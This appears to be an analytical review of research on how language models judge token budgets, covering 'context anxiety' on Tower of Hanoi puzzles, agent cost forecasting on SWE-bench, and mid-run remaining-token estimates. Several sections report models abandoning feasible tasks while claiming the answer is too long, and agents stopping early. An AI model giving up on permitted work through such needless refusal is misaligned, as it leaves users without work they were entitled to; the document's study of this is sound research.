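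A fuller test would have the model estimate the window size, tokens used and tokens left separately, with the window 10%, 50% and 90% full. It would cover prose, code and tool logs, remove earlier text in some sessions, and compare the model's estimates with a simple guess based on character count. Changing only the stated window size, from 200,000 to 1,000,000 tokens, would show whether that figure affects when the model starts to wrap up. This would directly test the explanation for Cognition's workaround.

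### Reports on newer models

Anthropic's post on long-running coding agents says that Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" early stopping, which let the company drop the context resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the behaviour was gone when the company ran the same software with Opus 4.5. Neither post gives a rate of early stopping for either model.

The improvement could come from better training or from greater ability on long tasks. It could also be related to the automatic figures, since Anthropic's current documentation does not list Opus 4.5 among the models that receive them. None of these explanations implies that Opus 4.5 estimates more accurately how much of the window it has used, because a model that cannot tell how much room is left can also work normally until it runs out.

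Anthropic still advises developers about models stopping early. The overview of model guides in its *Prompting best practices* lists "finishing long tasks" as a topic for Claude Fable 5.1 and "early stopping in long agent prompts" for Claude Haiku 5.5, but gives no cause. Neither model receives the automatic window figures, so misreading them can't be the reason. *Lost in Context* measured a related behaviour, models' refusals to write out long puzzle solutions, but the expected length of the answer can cause such a refusal even when the window is nearly empty.

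## Giving up on tasks judged too long to write out

A model may give up on a long answer because it expects to run out of tokens. Whether it should depends on how many tokens the answer needs and on the output limit. For example, if an answer needs 25,000 tokens and the limit is 64,000, a model that estimates 80,000 would give up needlessly, and so would one that correctly estimates 25,000 but assumes a limit of 8,000.

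In *Lost in Context* (ICML 2026), Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues investigated this behaviour, which they call "context anxiety". Cognition had used the term for Sonnet 4.5's hurrying as its context window filled up. They define it as generating text that doubts a task will fit within the model's token limits when the model has enough tokens to complete it. The term does not imply that the model has feelings. The researchers argue that context anxiety arises partly because models can't accurately estimate how many tokens a task requires.

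The main test uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of *n* disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution is to move the *n* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. This takes *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 moves, which equals 2ⁿ − 1. Eight disks take 255 moves and twelve take 4,095. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, although the method stays the same.

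### The 2025 dispute over output limits

A year earlier, the same puzzle had set off an argument about whether models were failing to reason or running out of tokens. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. The models had to list every move and could use up to 64,000 tokens per response. Their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point their reasoning traces also became shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on how models reason.

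The original test went up to 20 disks, according to *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Goedecke, 2025), a blog post criticising the paper. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens. At that rate, 64,000 tokens are enough for the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one, and 20 disks would need more than 10 million, so no model could have passed the largest tests, however well it reasoned. The original test also included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, and a model that correctly answered that they were unsolvable would have failed.

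The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Lawsen wrote the comment as a joke and that it contains many errors, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves. A corrected version acknowledges that most models failed before nine disks, where the answer still takes only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models may have stopped early because they misjudged their own limits. The evidence was a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Igbinedion and colleagues later tested a similar explanation.

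Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, but the trials were too few to give a reliable success rate. This shows that the models could reproduce a well-known algorithm, but not that they could carry it out for 32,767 moves without a mistake.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the tests with more than 12 disks and argued that the output limit could not explain the remaining failures. The first wrong move typically came too early for the response to have run out of tokens, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten.

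The expected length could still have changed how the models approached the puzzle. When Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 the ten-disk version, the model calculated in its trace that it needed 1,023 moves, called generating them all manually "impossible" and began looking for a shortcut. A faulty shortcut could also produce a wrong move early in the answer. Goedecke looked at traces from only this model.

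*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Tower of Hanoi test with a budget of 30,000 tokens. No response ran out of tokens, and the paper concludes that token limits were not the dominant factor. But a model that gives up early never reaches the limit, so this result can't show whether the model gave up because it expected the answer to be too long.

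Asking for a few moves at a time is a better test, because no single response has to be long. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, starting each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each number of disks from three to ten, and the model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. They conclude that output limits explain only part of the failures.

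A single mistake was enough to fail a trial, and, as with counting words one by one, even a small chance of error at each step makes a flawless run of 255 moves unlikely. Ordinary mistakes could therefore explain much of the collapse, even if the model never misjudged length, so this result isn't evidence of a sudden limit on reasoning either.

### Looking for statements that the answer is too long

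Igbinedion and colleagues tested six models on 30 problems at each of nine disk counts (two to eight, ten and twelve). They varied the names of the pegs to discourage memorised answers. After API errors, 1,585 of the 1,620 runs were usable. They prompted the models to write every move on its own line and did not mention an output limit.

Judge models then checked each reasoning trace for statements that the final answer would be too long, impractical or infeasible to write out in full. The researchers classed a failure as "anxiety-driven" if the model abandoned the task while claiming it lacked the resources, and as "capability-driven" if the model attempted the task and got it wrong.

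| Model | Share of failures classed as anxiety-driven | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks | Accuracy, 12 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 41% | 8% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% | 29% | 5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 34% | 7% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% | 61% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 55% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

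Giving up accounted for most failures in only two of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave up least often but was the least accurate with eight and ten disks, so how often a model gives up is a poor predictor of its accuracy.

To estimate the effect on accuracy, the researchers used a regression that adjusts for the model and the number of disks:

*Y* = *α* + *β*·*C* + *μ*(model) + *γ*(disks) + *ε*

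Here *Y* is whether the answer was correct, *C* is whether the trace contained statements of context anxiety, and *ε* is the variation that the other terms don't explain. The estimate of *β* was −0.153, so accuracy was 15.3 percentage points lower when the trace contained such statements. In a similar regression on 1,007 correct answers, those with the statements used about 2,320 more tokens, an increase of 54%.

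The researchers also compared the models' estimates of token use with actual use. On average, the estimates were 24% too high when the trace contained statements that the answer was too long, and 19% too low when it didn't. The researchers conclude that models overestimate what a task requires and therefore give up on it.

### Some answers really were too long

The paper says all the problems were well within the models' token limits, but its figures contradict this for the two Claude models. It estimates that a move takes about 25 tokens with Claude's tokenizers and 13 with the others.

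| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 13 per move | Tokens at 25 per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,651 | 3,175 |
| 8 | 255 | 3,315 | 6,375 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 13,299 | 25,575 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 53,235 | 102,375 |

Both Claude models had an output limit of 64,000 tokens. With 12 disks, the list of moves alone would need about 102,000 tokens, so a model would have been right to say the answer was too long. With 10 disks, the answer would need about 25,600 tokens and leave more than 38,000 for reasoning, so the limit was no reason to refuse.

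The 12-disk problems could account for a large share of Sonnet 3.7's refusals. With 30 runs per disk count, its accuracy figures imply about 86 failures, and 73.4% of them, about 63, were attributed to context anxiety. All 30 runs with 12 disks failed, and the paper says the model refused nearly all of the hardest problems. So nearly half of the refusals attributed to context anxiety may have been correct.

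DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking had limits of 60,000 tokens. Listing the moves for 12 disks would leave them fewer than 7,000 for reasoning, and R1 used about 8,000 reasoning tokens on competition mathematics in Marjanović and colleagues' tests. Refusing would have been reasonable for these models too. Only o4-mini, with a limit of 128,000, had ample room.

The paper's figures don't fully agree. If a 12-disk answer needs 102,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5 could not have solved any of these problems within its 64,000-token limit, yet its reported accuracy is 2%. The answer would fit only if each move took no more than 15 tokens, so the figure of 25 tokens per move may be too high. The 2% figure is also odd, because one correct answer in 30 would be 3%. Counting the tokens in a few complete answers with Claude's tokenizer would show whether they fit within the limit.

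### Whether wrong estimates caused the refusals

If a model gives up because it overestimates the length of an answer, it must make that estimate before giving up. Igbinedion and colleagues instead showed the model its finished solution and told it to count the tokens, excluding the reasoning, so its reply is a count of existing text rather than a forecast.

The overestimate could also arise because the model stopped partway through a solution but counted all of it. Suppose a model writes 200 of the 255 moves for eight disks and then stops. At 13 tokens per move, it has written 2,600 tokens. If it estimates the length of the complete solution instead, it will answer 3,315, which is 28% too high. Giving up would then cause the overestimate, the reverse of what the researchers propose.

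The difference between +24% and −19% may partly reflect which models and problems are in each group. Statements about length were more common with more disks, and the failures involving them came disproportionately from Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1. An estimate of 13 tokens per move would be nearly right for DeepSeek but too low by almost half for Claude. The paper adjusts for model and disk count when estimating the effect on accuracy but reports no such adjustment for the token estimates.

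The researchers also didn't ask the models what they thought the output limit was. Since the prompt didn't state it, a model could only guess from its training. Older models often had much lower limits, so a model could correctly estimate that an answer would take 25,000 tokens and still conclude that it wouldn't fit.

The lower accuracy has another possible explanation. A model that has lost track of the disks may be more likely to start discussing shortcuts and the length of the answer, in which case the statement would be a result of the difficulty. The regression can't rule this out because it adjusts only for the number of disks and the model, not for how a particular attempt was going.

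The 54% increase in tokens may have a similar explanation. The shortest correct answer for a given number of disks always has the same number of moves, so most of the extra tokens were probably in the reasoning trace. A longer trace has more places for a remark about length, so these remarks may be more common in long traces without causing the extra length.

A randomised test could separate these possibilities. The tester would give each model the ten-disk puzzle many times, randomly varying whether the prompt stated the answer's true length, the output limit, both or neither. If the true length alone reduced refusals, wrong forecasts were probably contributing to them. If only the limit helped, the models had probably underestimated it. If nothing helped, the refusals may reflect a tendency to avoid long, repetitive answers for reasons unrelated to tokens.

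### How reliable the judges were

The judge models are instructed to count any remark that listing every move would be impractical, even if the model never mentions a token limit. This is broader than the definition of context anxiety. Goedecke observed that R1 often called the task tedious and then completed the sequence anyway, and a judge could easily count such a remark as context anxiety. The judges also didn't check whether the answer would have fitted, so a correct statement that a 12-disk solution wouldn't fit counted as well.

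To check the judges, three people labelled 50 of the traces. Agreement between the judges and the people was modest, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The people agreed with one another only slightly better, at 0.48, which suggests that the category itself is hard to apply.

The judges wrongly flagged 21.2% of the traces in which the people found no such statement, and missed 20.0% of those in which they did. They classed 19.7% of o4-mini's failures as anxiety-driven, 10.7% of Sonnet 4.5's and 5.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's, all below their false-positive rate. With only 50 labelled traces, the true error rate for each model could be quite different, but the test doesn't establish that these three models gave up in this way at all.

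Random labelling errors would usually make the measured effect on accuracy too small, so the true difference could be larger than 15.3 points. But if judges are more likely to flag the long, confused traces that often precede a wrong answer, the errors would exaggerate the difference.

### A second puzzle with short answers

The researchers repeated the test with a second puzzle, finding the shortest path through a grid with blocked cells. Accuracy was again lower when the judges found statements about length. But correct answers with such statements had fewer tokens than those without them, the reverse of the Tower of Hanoi result. The researchers nevertheless say in the appendix that the effects go in the same direction for both puzzles.

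The grid puzzle is also a poor test of whether models give up on long answers. The appendix's estimate of about 6,900 output tokens for the largest grids, which have 12 cells on each side, assumes that the model prints the whole grid after every move. The prompt requires only lines such as "Move UP", and the solution's 24 lines would take roughly 100 tokens at about four tokens each. A statement that such an answer is too long can't be a reasonable judgement about the output limit, and some of the statements that the judges flagged may have been about the search for a path instead.

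### Training a model to keep going

If models give up unnecessarily, training them on examples in which a model doesn't give up might help. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model from OpenAI, on traces from several models. They kept only traces that led to a correct answer and contained no detected statements about excessive length. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning but not the final list of moves. As a control, they trained another copy on the same amount of data without removing traces that contained such statements.

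For the Tower of Hanoi, the filtered training examples had even numbers of disks and the test problems had odd numbers. Neither copy trained on any grids. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers out of 30:

| Test | Before training | Filtered traces | All correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| 5 disks | 23 | 25 | 14 |
| 7 disks | 1 | 2 | 0 |
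| 5 × 5 grid | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 grid | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With filtered traces, the model solved two more five-disk problems and one more seven-disk problem than before, differences that could easily be due to chance. It improved more on the smallest grids, but most of that improvement also appeared in the control, so little of it can be due to the filter.

The filter did make a clear difference with five disks, where the model trained on filtered traces solved 25 problems and the control solved 14. This may be because the filter removed statements about length, or because it changed the training examples in other ways. Statements about length were more common on harder problems and in longer traces, so filtering probably left more short traces from easy problems. A control with the same mix of disk counts and trace lengths would help distinguish the two explanations.

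Training roughly halved the rate of detected statements, from 0.28 to 0.12 with five disks and from 0.63 to 0.34 with seven. The drop with seven disks amounts to about nine fewer runs in 30, but the model solved only one more problem, so giving up was evidently not its main obstacle at that size. In some groups of wrong answers, the trained model generated as many as 38,000 tokens on average. Continuing can therefore waste tokens too, which is also a problem for agents.

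The researchers say they measured how accurately the model estimated token counts after training, but the paper doesn't report the results. The model may have learned to estimate length better, or it may only have learned to leave out remarks about length because its training examples contained none.

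## Forecasting an agent's token use before a task begins

A coding agent can use millions of tokens on a single bug, although it writes only a small fraction of them, while the longest answer in the Tower of Hanoi tests needs about 100,000. Bai, Huang and colleagues found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that agents fixing software used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. Most of these tokens were input. Each time the agent calls the model, its software usually resends the whole conversation, including every file and test result so far, and the provider counts all of it.

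### Reading the same text many times

Suppose the first call has an input of *L* tokens and the context grows by *g* tokens per call. Call number *k* then reads *L* + (*k* − 1)*g* tokens, and *K* calls together read

*KL* + *gK*(*K* − 1)/2.

With *L* = 10,000 and *g* = 2,000, the totals are:

| Calls | Input of the last call | Total input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 48,000 | 580,000 |
| 30 | 68,000 | 1,170,000 |
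| 40 | 88,000 | 1,960,000 |

If a forecast assumes an agent will make 20 calls and it makes 40, the forecast is too low by a factor of 2 for calls and 3.4 for tokens. Even ten more calls than expected would double the total token use.

Token use also depends on the order of the work. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, show that if one stage of a task adds *g* tokens to the context and *n* calls follow, the agent reads *n* × *g* more tokens over those calls. A 10,000-token log therefore adds 180,000 tokens to the total if the agent opens it in the second of 20 calls, but 20,000 if it opens it in the eighteenth.

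The formula assumes steady growth and no deletions. *Green SARC* (2026) proves the same result under these assumptions, but found that total input grew more slowly than the formula predicts in a replay of 8,902 real chat conversations. For coding agents, *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) fitted a quadratic curve to measured costs, though over only five turns. Software that summarises or deletes old text slows the growth. If it capped the context in the example at 30,000 tokens, 20 calls would read 490,000 tokens and 40 calls would read 1,090,000, so the twofold error in calls would cause only a 2.2-fold error in tokens.

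A token total also doesn't determine the bill, because providers charge much less for input they have stored from an earlier call. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran the open model Kimi K3 on coding tasks 2,700 times and found that output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. But Bai and colleagues found that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, stored input was the largest part of the cost at every stage of the work. Predicting the bill therefore requires separate forecasts for input and output.

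### Eight models' forecasts

Bai and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported on the code-hosting site GitHub, each with its code repository and tests. They ran every problem four times with each of eight models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. The software kept the full history in context throughout each run, as the formula assumes.

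In separate runs, each model forecast its token use on the same problems, three times per problem. The model had its usual tools and could read files and run existing tests, but it was told not to attempt a fix. It had to give its expected input and output tokens, a breakdown by stage of work and a confidence level. It was also told not to round to hundreds or thousands, so the precision of a forecast doesn't indicate how sure the model was.

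The forecasts correlated only weakly to moderately with actual use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which means that even after the best straight-line correction, the forecasts account for about 15% of the variance in those tokens. Input was usually harder to forecast than output, as one would expect if errors in the number of calls are magnified. Kimi K2 was the exception, and its input correlation of 0.38 was the highest of any model's.

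Every model also forecast too few tokens. The shortfall was largest for input, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached the millions. This bias is separate from the low correlations, because underestimating every task by the same proportion would not affect them. Uncertainty alone does not explain the bias either, since a forecaster with no information about individual tasks could guess the median every time and be too high on half of them.

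### Why the forecasts were too low

One possible cause is the worked example in the prompt, which showed an agent inspecting a repository and forecasting 1,250,000 input tokens and 18,500 output tokens. Models might have stayed close to those numbers, so Bai and colleagues repeated the test without the example. Most models then did not follow the instruction to estimate instead of fixing the problem, so the results cover only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Their forecasts fell even further short, and the correlations dropped to between 0.12 and 0.21.

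The example therefore didn't cause the underestimates, at least for these two models. It may still have pulled the forecasts up towards 1,250,000, in which case the models' forecasts without it would be even lower than the main results show. It probably also taught the models something about how to forecast, since raising every forecast by the same amount would not have improved the correlations.

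The models may also have overlooked the repeated reading. In the 20-call example, an agent that counted each piece of text once would forecast 48,000 input tokens instead of 580,000, too low by a factor of 12. With 40 calls, it would forecast 88,000 instead of 1,960,000, too low by a factor of 22. Its forecasts would rise much more slowly than the true totals, much like the pattern Bai and colleagues found. Their worked example doesn't mention that later calls will read the initial files again. It allows 450,000 tokens for the initial reading, but the files it lists there add up to only about 130,000.

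This explanation is untested. One test would be to ask the agent to predict the number of calls and the growth per call, then calculate the total with the formula. If the calculated total were much more accurate than the agent's own estimate, the agent could predict what it would do but had added up the tokens wrongly.

Failed attempts could also explain some of the shortfall. The prompt asked what it would take to complete the task, but every model failed on 100 of the 500 problems. Models generally used more tokens on those than on the problems they all solved, and Kimi K2 used about 2 million more. Bai and colleagues suggest that models can't reliably recognise an unsolvable task, so they keep searching and rereading files. An agent that forecasts the tokens needed for a successful fix would leave out this extra use.

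### How much repeated runs differ

Two runs of the same agent on the same task can use very different numbers of tokens, even with the model's temperature set to 0, which is meant to remove chance from its choice of tokens. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) explains that a model's output still varies slightly on shared servers, and that one different tool call can change the rest of the run.

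Bai and colleagues found that the highest token count among the four runs was, on average, about twice the lowest. The largest gap was about thirtyfold, but this was a rare extreme among 4,000 sets of four runs (500 problems for each of eight models). Ouyang and colleagues and Smékal both quote only the thirtyfold figure when they introduce the problem, which makes ordinary variation sound much larger than it is.

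Smékal's own measurements agree with the twofold average. They cover only five SWE-bench Verified tasks, but with 15 repeats for each combination of task, wording and effort setting. The typical geometric standard deviation was 1.34. If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about two-thirds of runs fall between 75% and 134% of the typical cost. Among four runs with that spread, the most expensive would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest.

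As with ordinary answers, this variation limits even a forecaster who knows a task's typical token use exactly. A twofold gap among four runs implies a geometric standard deviation of about 1.4. If the typical run of a task uses 1,000,000 tokens, about half of all runs would use between 800,000 and 1,250,000, and 90% would use between 575,000 and 1,740,000. A forecast of 1,000,000 would therefore often miss by a quarter. The actual extremes are wider, because a bell curve with this spread would almost never produce the observed thirtyfold gap.

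This variation rules out precise forecasts of single runs, and Bai and colleagues argue that it makes forecasting fundamentally difficult. However, it doesn't explain correlations below 0.4. If the typical totals of different tasks had a geometric standard deviation of 2, a forecaster that knew each task's typical total would reach a correlation of about 0.90 with the totals of single runs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

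Smékal's results also suggest that much better forecasts are possible. Predictions based only on the other four tasks had a correlation of 0.08 with the cost of individual runs. After one 11-cent trial run of the new task, the correlation rose to 0.72. The five tasks were unusually easy to tell apart, since their median costs ranged from $0.11 to $1.16, so 0.72 isn't directly comparable with Bai and colleagues' 0.39. But one run could not have helped this much if chance determined most of the cost.

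The spread in token use across Smékal's runs also grew almost in proportion to the average. A forecast range should therefore be a percentage or a factor rather than a fixed number of tokens. A margin of 200,000 tokens would be far too wide for a task that uses 100,000 and too narrow for one that uses 3 million.

A forecaster also needs to know the agent's effort setting, task description and model. Raising Kimi K3's effort setting from low to maximum increased the average cost from $0.12 to $0.56. Shortening a detailed task description to a brief user story raised the cost by about 30% on average, but by 13% on one task and 115% on another. In Bai and colleagues' tests, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5.

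### Past runs and human ratings as baselines

Ouyang and colleagues compare newer models' forecasts with a constant guess, which Bai and colleagues don't do for theirs. They used 144 SWE-bench Verified tasks and let each agent inspect the files before forecasting. The constant guess was the same model's median token use on other tasks.

| Model | Average error, agent's forecast | Average error, past median | Reduction |
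|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 152,000 | 179,000 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138,900 | 171,000 | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 163,600 | 193,000 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 194,500 | 232,000 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 221,000 | 284,000 | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 264,800 | 302,000 | 12% |

Every model beat the baseline, but not by much. GPT-5.4's average error was about a third of its average use of 476,000 tokens. A statistical predictor trained on past runs did only slightly better at this stage, with an error of 144,000 tokens.

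The agents also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the true total 90% of the time. In repeated runs of 48 tasks from four benchmarks, GPT-5.4's ranges contained it only 52.7% of the time. The model was overconfident even though its ranges were 354,000 tokens wide on average.

Human difficulty ratings are another possible baseline. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need for each SWE-bench Verified problem, and Bai and colleagues compared these estimates with token use. The Kendall correlation was 0.32, which is the share of task pairs that the two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, those shares would be 66% and 34%.

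Bai and colleagues call experts' difficulty ratings a weak predictor of an agent's token use. Of the tasks that experts rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Of the tasks rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes. A developer may fix a bug in minutes because they know where to look, while an agent has to search many files to find it.

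Even so, the ratings may be as informative as the agents' own forecasts. Kendall correlations are usually lower than ordinary ones for the same data. For bell-shaped data, a Kendall correlation of 0.32 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.48. The comparison is rough because token counts are heavily skewed and the ratings had only three levels in this analysis. A fair comparison would use Kendall correlations for both the ratings and the forecasts.

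### The cost of making a forecast

An agent that inspects a repository before forecasting rereads its accumulated context with every call, so the forecast itself can be expensive. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the task, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32% as much. Forecasts by Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 cost more than twice as much as the task and were still not the most accurate. With those two models, running the task would have been cheaper than forecasting it and would have shown the exact cost.

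If a user gets a forecast for every task and skips those that look too expensive, Sonnet 4.5's forecasts save money only if the skipped tasks would have made up more than 32% of the total cost. For GPT-5.2, the threshold is below 6%. Forecasting could cost less in practice if the agent kept what it had read and went straight on to the fix, since it would have had to explore the code anyway. Bai and colleagues ran the forecasts separately, so their figures don't include this saving.

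### Flagging expensive tasks

Bai and colleagues suggest using forecasts to warn users about expensive tasks or to ask for approval before an agent starts. By a rough calculation, if forecasts and actual totals followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.39, a provider that flagged the 50 of 500 tasks with the highest forecasts would catch about 13 of the 50 most expensive. Picking 50 tasks at random would catch five. This is good enough for a warning that the user can dismiss, but a provider that automatically refused the flagged tasks would refuse many ordinary ones. The provider would also have to flag tasks by rank or correct the forecasts first, because a fixed threshold of a million tokens would miss many tasks whose forecasts were too low.

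The forecasts are much less suitable for a fixed price or a strict token budget. A budget equal to the forecast would leave many runs unfinished after the user had paid for most of the work. Multiplying every forecast by a factor based on past runs would correct the average shortfall, but individual tasks could still cost far more than predicted. Even with a trial run of the same task, Smékal had to multiply the predicted cost by 1.9 to cover 90% of the other combinations of wording and effort.

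## Re-estimating remaining tokens while an agent works

An agent partway through a task has evidence it lacked at the start, such as the files it has read, the tests that have failed and the size of its calls so far. It could use this to forecast more accurately how many more tokens it will need. Two studies from 2026 tested how well agents do this.

### Replaying a run turn by turn

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) first recorded complete runs by five models without asking for any estimates. They then showed each model its own run up to a given turn and asked how many more tokens it would need, repeating this for every turn except the last. The model had to reply with a range, such as 800 to 1,200 tokens, or with the word "impossible" if it thought the run could no longer succeed within its token budget. The researchers knew from the recording how many tokens the model had actually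 used after that turn and whether the run had succeeded.

Asking for estimates during a live run would be closer to real use, but the estimates would add to the token total. Replaying a recorded run avoids this and also prevents an estimate from influencing the result, because the rest of the run has already happened.

Each question included the number of tokens used in every completed turn, so the model didn't have to count its past use, and errors in judging its position in the context window couldn't affect its answer. On coding tasks, the figures also excluded text that the agent rereads on each call, so the model didn't have to account for repeated input, which complicates forecasts of total use. It only had to predict how many turns were left and how much new text each would add.

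Three of the tasks had token budgets. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, and its budget was 2,500 tokens. Search-R1 consists of questions that require searching for information, and its budget was 3,500 tokens. SWE-bench consists of software problems, and each model's budget for it was a median based on that model's own runs. GPT-5.2 Instant ran with reasoning turned off and the other models at a low reasoning setting, so the results may not hold for models that reason at length before estimating.

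The ICML 2026 conference lists the same study under the title *Towards Budget-Aware Agents*, which is therefore not independent evidence.

### Scoring a range

Let *R* be the true number of tokens remaining and let the model's range run from *a* to *b*. If the range contains *R*, its score is

1 − (*b* − *a*)/*R*,

or 0 if that number is negative. A range that misses *R* scores 0. The researchers score only runs that succeeded, and the answer "impossible" also scores 0 on these. With 1,000 tokens remaining, three possible ranges would score as follows:

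| Range | Width | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 to 1,200 | 400 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 900 to 2,100 | 1,200 | Yes | 0 |
| 400 to 900 | 500 | No | 0 |

The score rewards narrow ranges so strongly that the range with the highest average score may exclude the true number almost half the time. If the number of remaining tokens is equally likely to be anything from 500 to 1,500, a range of 600 to 1,500 would contain it 90% of the time but score only 0.14 on average. The highest average score, 0.30, comes from a range of about 955 to 1,500, which contains the true number 55% of the time.

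The prompt had a similar ambiguity. The range had to be as tight as possible while still containing the true number, but the prompt didn't specify a confidence level for judging coverage.

### Coverage on the token tasks

The table shows interval coverage on successful runs, with each model's task success rate in brackets.

| Model | Sokoban | Search-R1 | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.4% (56.2%) | 23.1% (75.8%) | 30.3% (71.9%) |
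| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.1% (51.6%) | 36.5% (71.1%) | 22.3% (68.8%) |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 36.0% (35.2%) | 21.4% (68.0%) | 44.3% (57.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% (39.1%) | 20.7% (53.9%) | 23.2% (68.8%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 10.8% (7.0%) | 0.0% (35.2%) | 6.5% (33.3%) |

Every model's ranges contained the true remainder less than half the time on each of these tasks. Some of the figures are based on little data. The paper says that each combination of model and task produced 2,000 to 3,000 estimates, but Opus averaged only 1.78 turns per run on Search-R1. Since the researchers didn't ask for an estimate after the last turn, 128 runs would produce about 100 estimates. Qwen solved only nine of its 128 Sokoban puzzles, so its coverage there is based on nine runs.

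Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between task success and coverage, and conclude that doing a task well and forecasting how many tokens it will take are largely separate abilities. The paper also gives 0.35 as the correlation for two other pairs of measures, so it isn't clear which pair it belongs to. In the table above, the correlation between task success and coverage is about 0.44, but almost all of it comes from Qwen, which did badly on both. Among the other four models the correlation is about −0.06, which supports the researchers' conclusion, at least for those four.

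Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true number, is a safer basis for comparison than the paper's average scores. Gemini's coverage on Sokoban is only 8.8%, so under the formula its average score can't exceed 0.088, but the paper reports 0.313. The reported average may include credit for correctly answering "impossible", as the reward used in training did.

### Why the ranges were too low

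When a range missed, it was more often too low than too high. This was true of all five models on every task and at every stage of the runs, and the bias was strongest in Gemini and Qwen. The models had been told how many tokens they had already used, so they must have underestimated the number of turns left or the text per turn, rather than miscounted their past usage.

Failed runs may account for part of this bias, as with forecasts made before a task begins, because the count of low and high misses appears to include those runs. Counting the misses separately for successful runs would show how much of the bias remains when the model is right about the outcome.

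Lin and colleagues attribute the bias to overconfidence because weaker models underestimated more. But they didn't ask the models how confident they were, and weaker models also fail more often, so failed runs could explain the same pattern.

### Recognising a failing run

In runs that eventually failed, more than 70% of the models' estimates still rated success as possible after 60% of the budget was used. This share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Lin and colleagues conclude that models detect failure too late for the warning to help much.

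Some of this delay is unavoidable, because a run that ends in failure may still have had a good chance at the 60% mark. Suppose 100 runs look equally promising at that point and 55 of them succeed. A model that estimates the odds correctly but has to choose between "possible" and "impossible" should call all 100 possible, including the 45 that fail. Asking for a probability of success would show whether the model detects the growing risk.

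Evidence also suggests that the models could have warned earlier. On the three token tasks, the five models together answered "impossible" only 17 times on runs that succeeded. They could have given more warnings, and so caught more failures, before false alarms became common.

The judgements didn't always improve as the run went on. The researchers scored them with macro-F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that gives equal weight to possible and impossible cases. Gemini scored 40.0% on Sokoban after the first turn and 61.9% over all turns, but Qwen's score on SWE-bench was lower over all turns (35.1%) than after the first (47.6%). These comparisons are hard to interpret because the all-turn score gives more weight to long runs, which contribute more judgements and may be harder to judge. Comparing early and late judgements from the same runs, with equal weight for each run, would avoid this problem.

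### The Warehouse test

The fourth task, Warehouse, has no token budget. The model manages a distributor's stock over 24 weeks and forecasts how much money, time and storage space it still needs. Coverage ranged from 17.3% for Sonnet and Qwen to 50.2% for Gemini.

The researchers compared these forecasts with a simple extrapolation of past use. The models usually did better than the extrapolation for storage, but often didn't for spending. The paper reports no such comparison for the token tasks, so it doesn't show whether the models' token ranges were better than a simple guess.

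### Stopping when the model answers "impossible"

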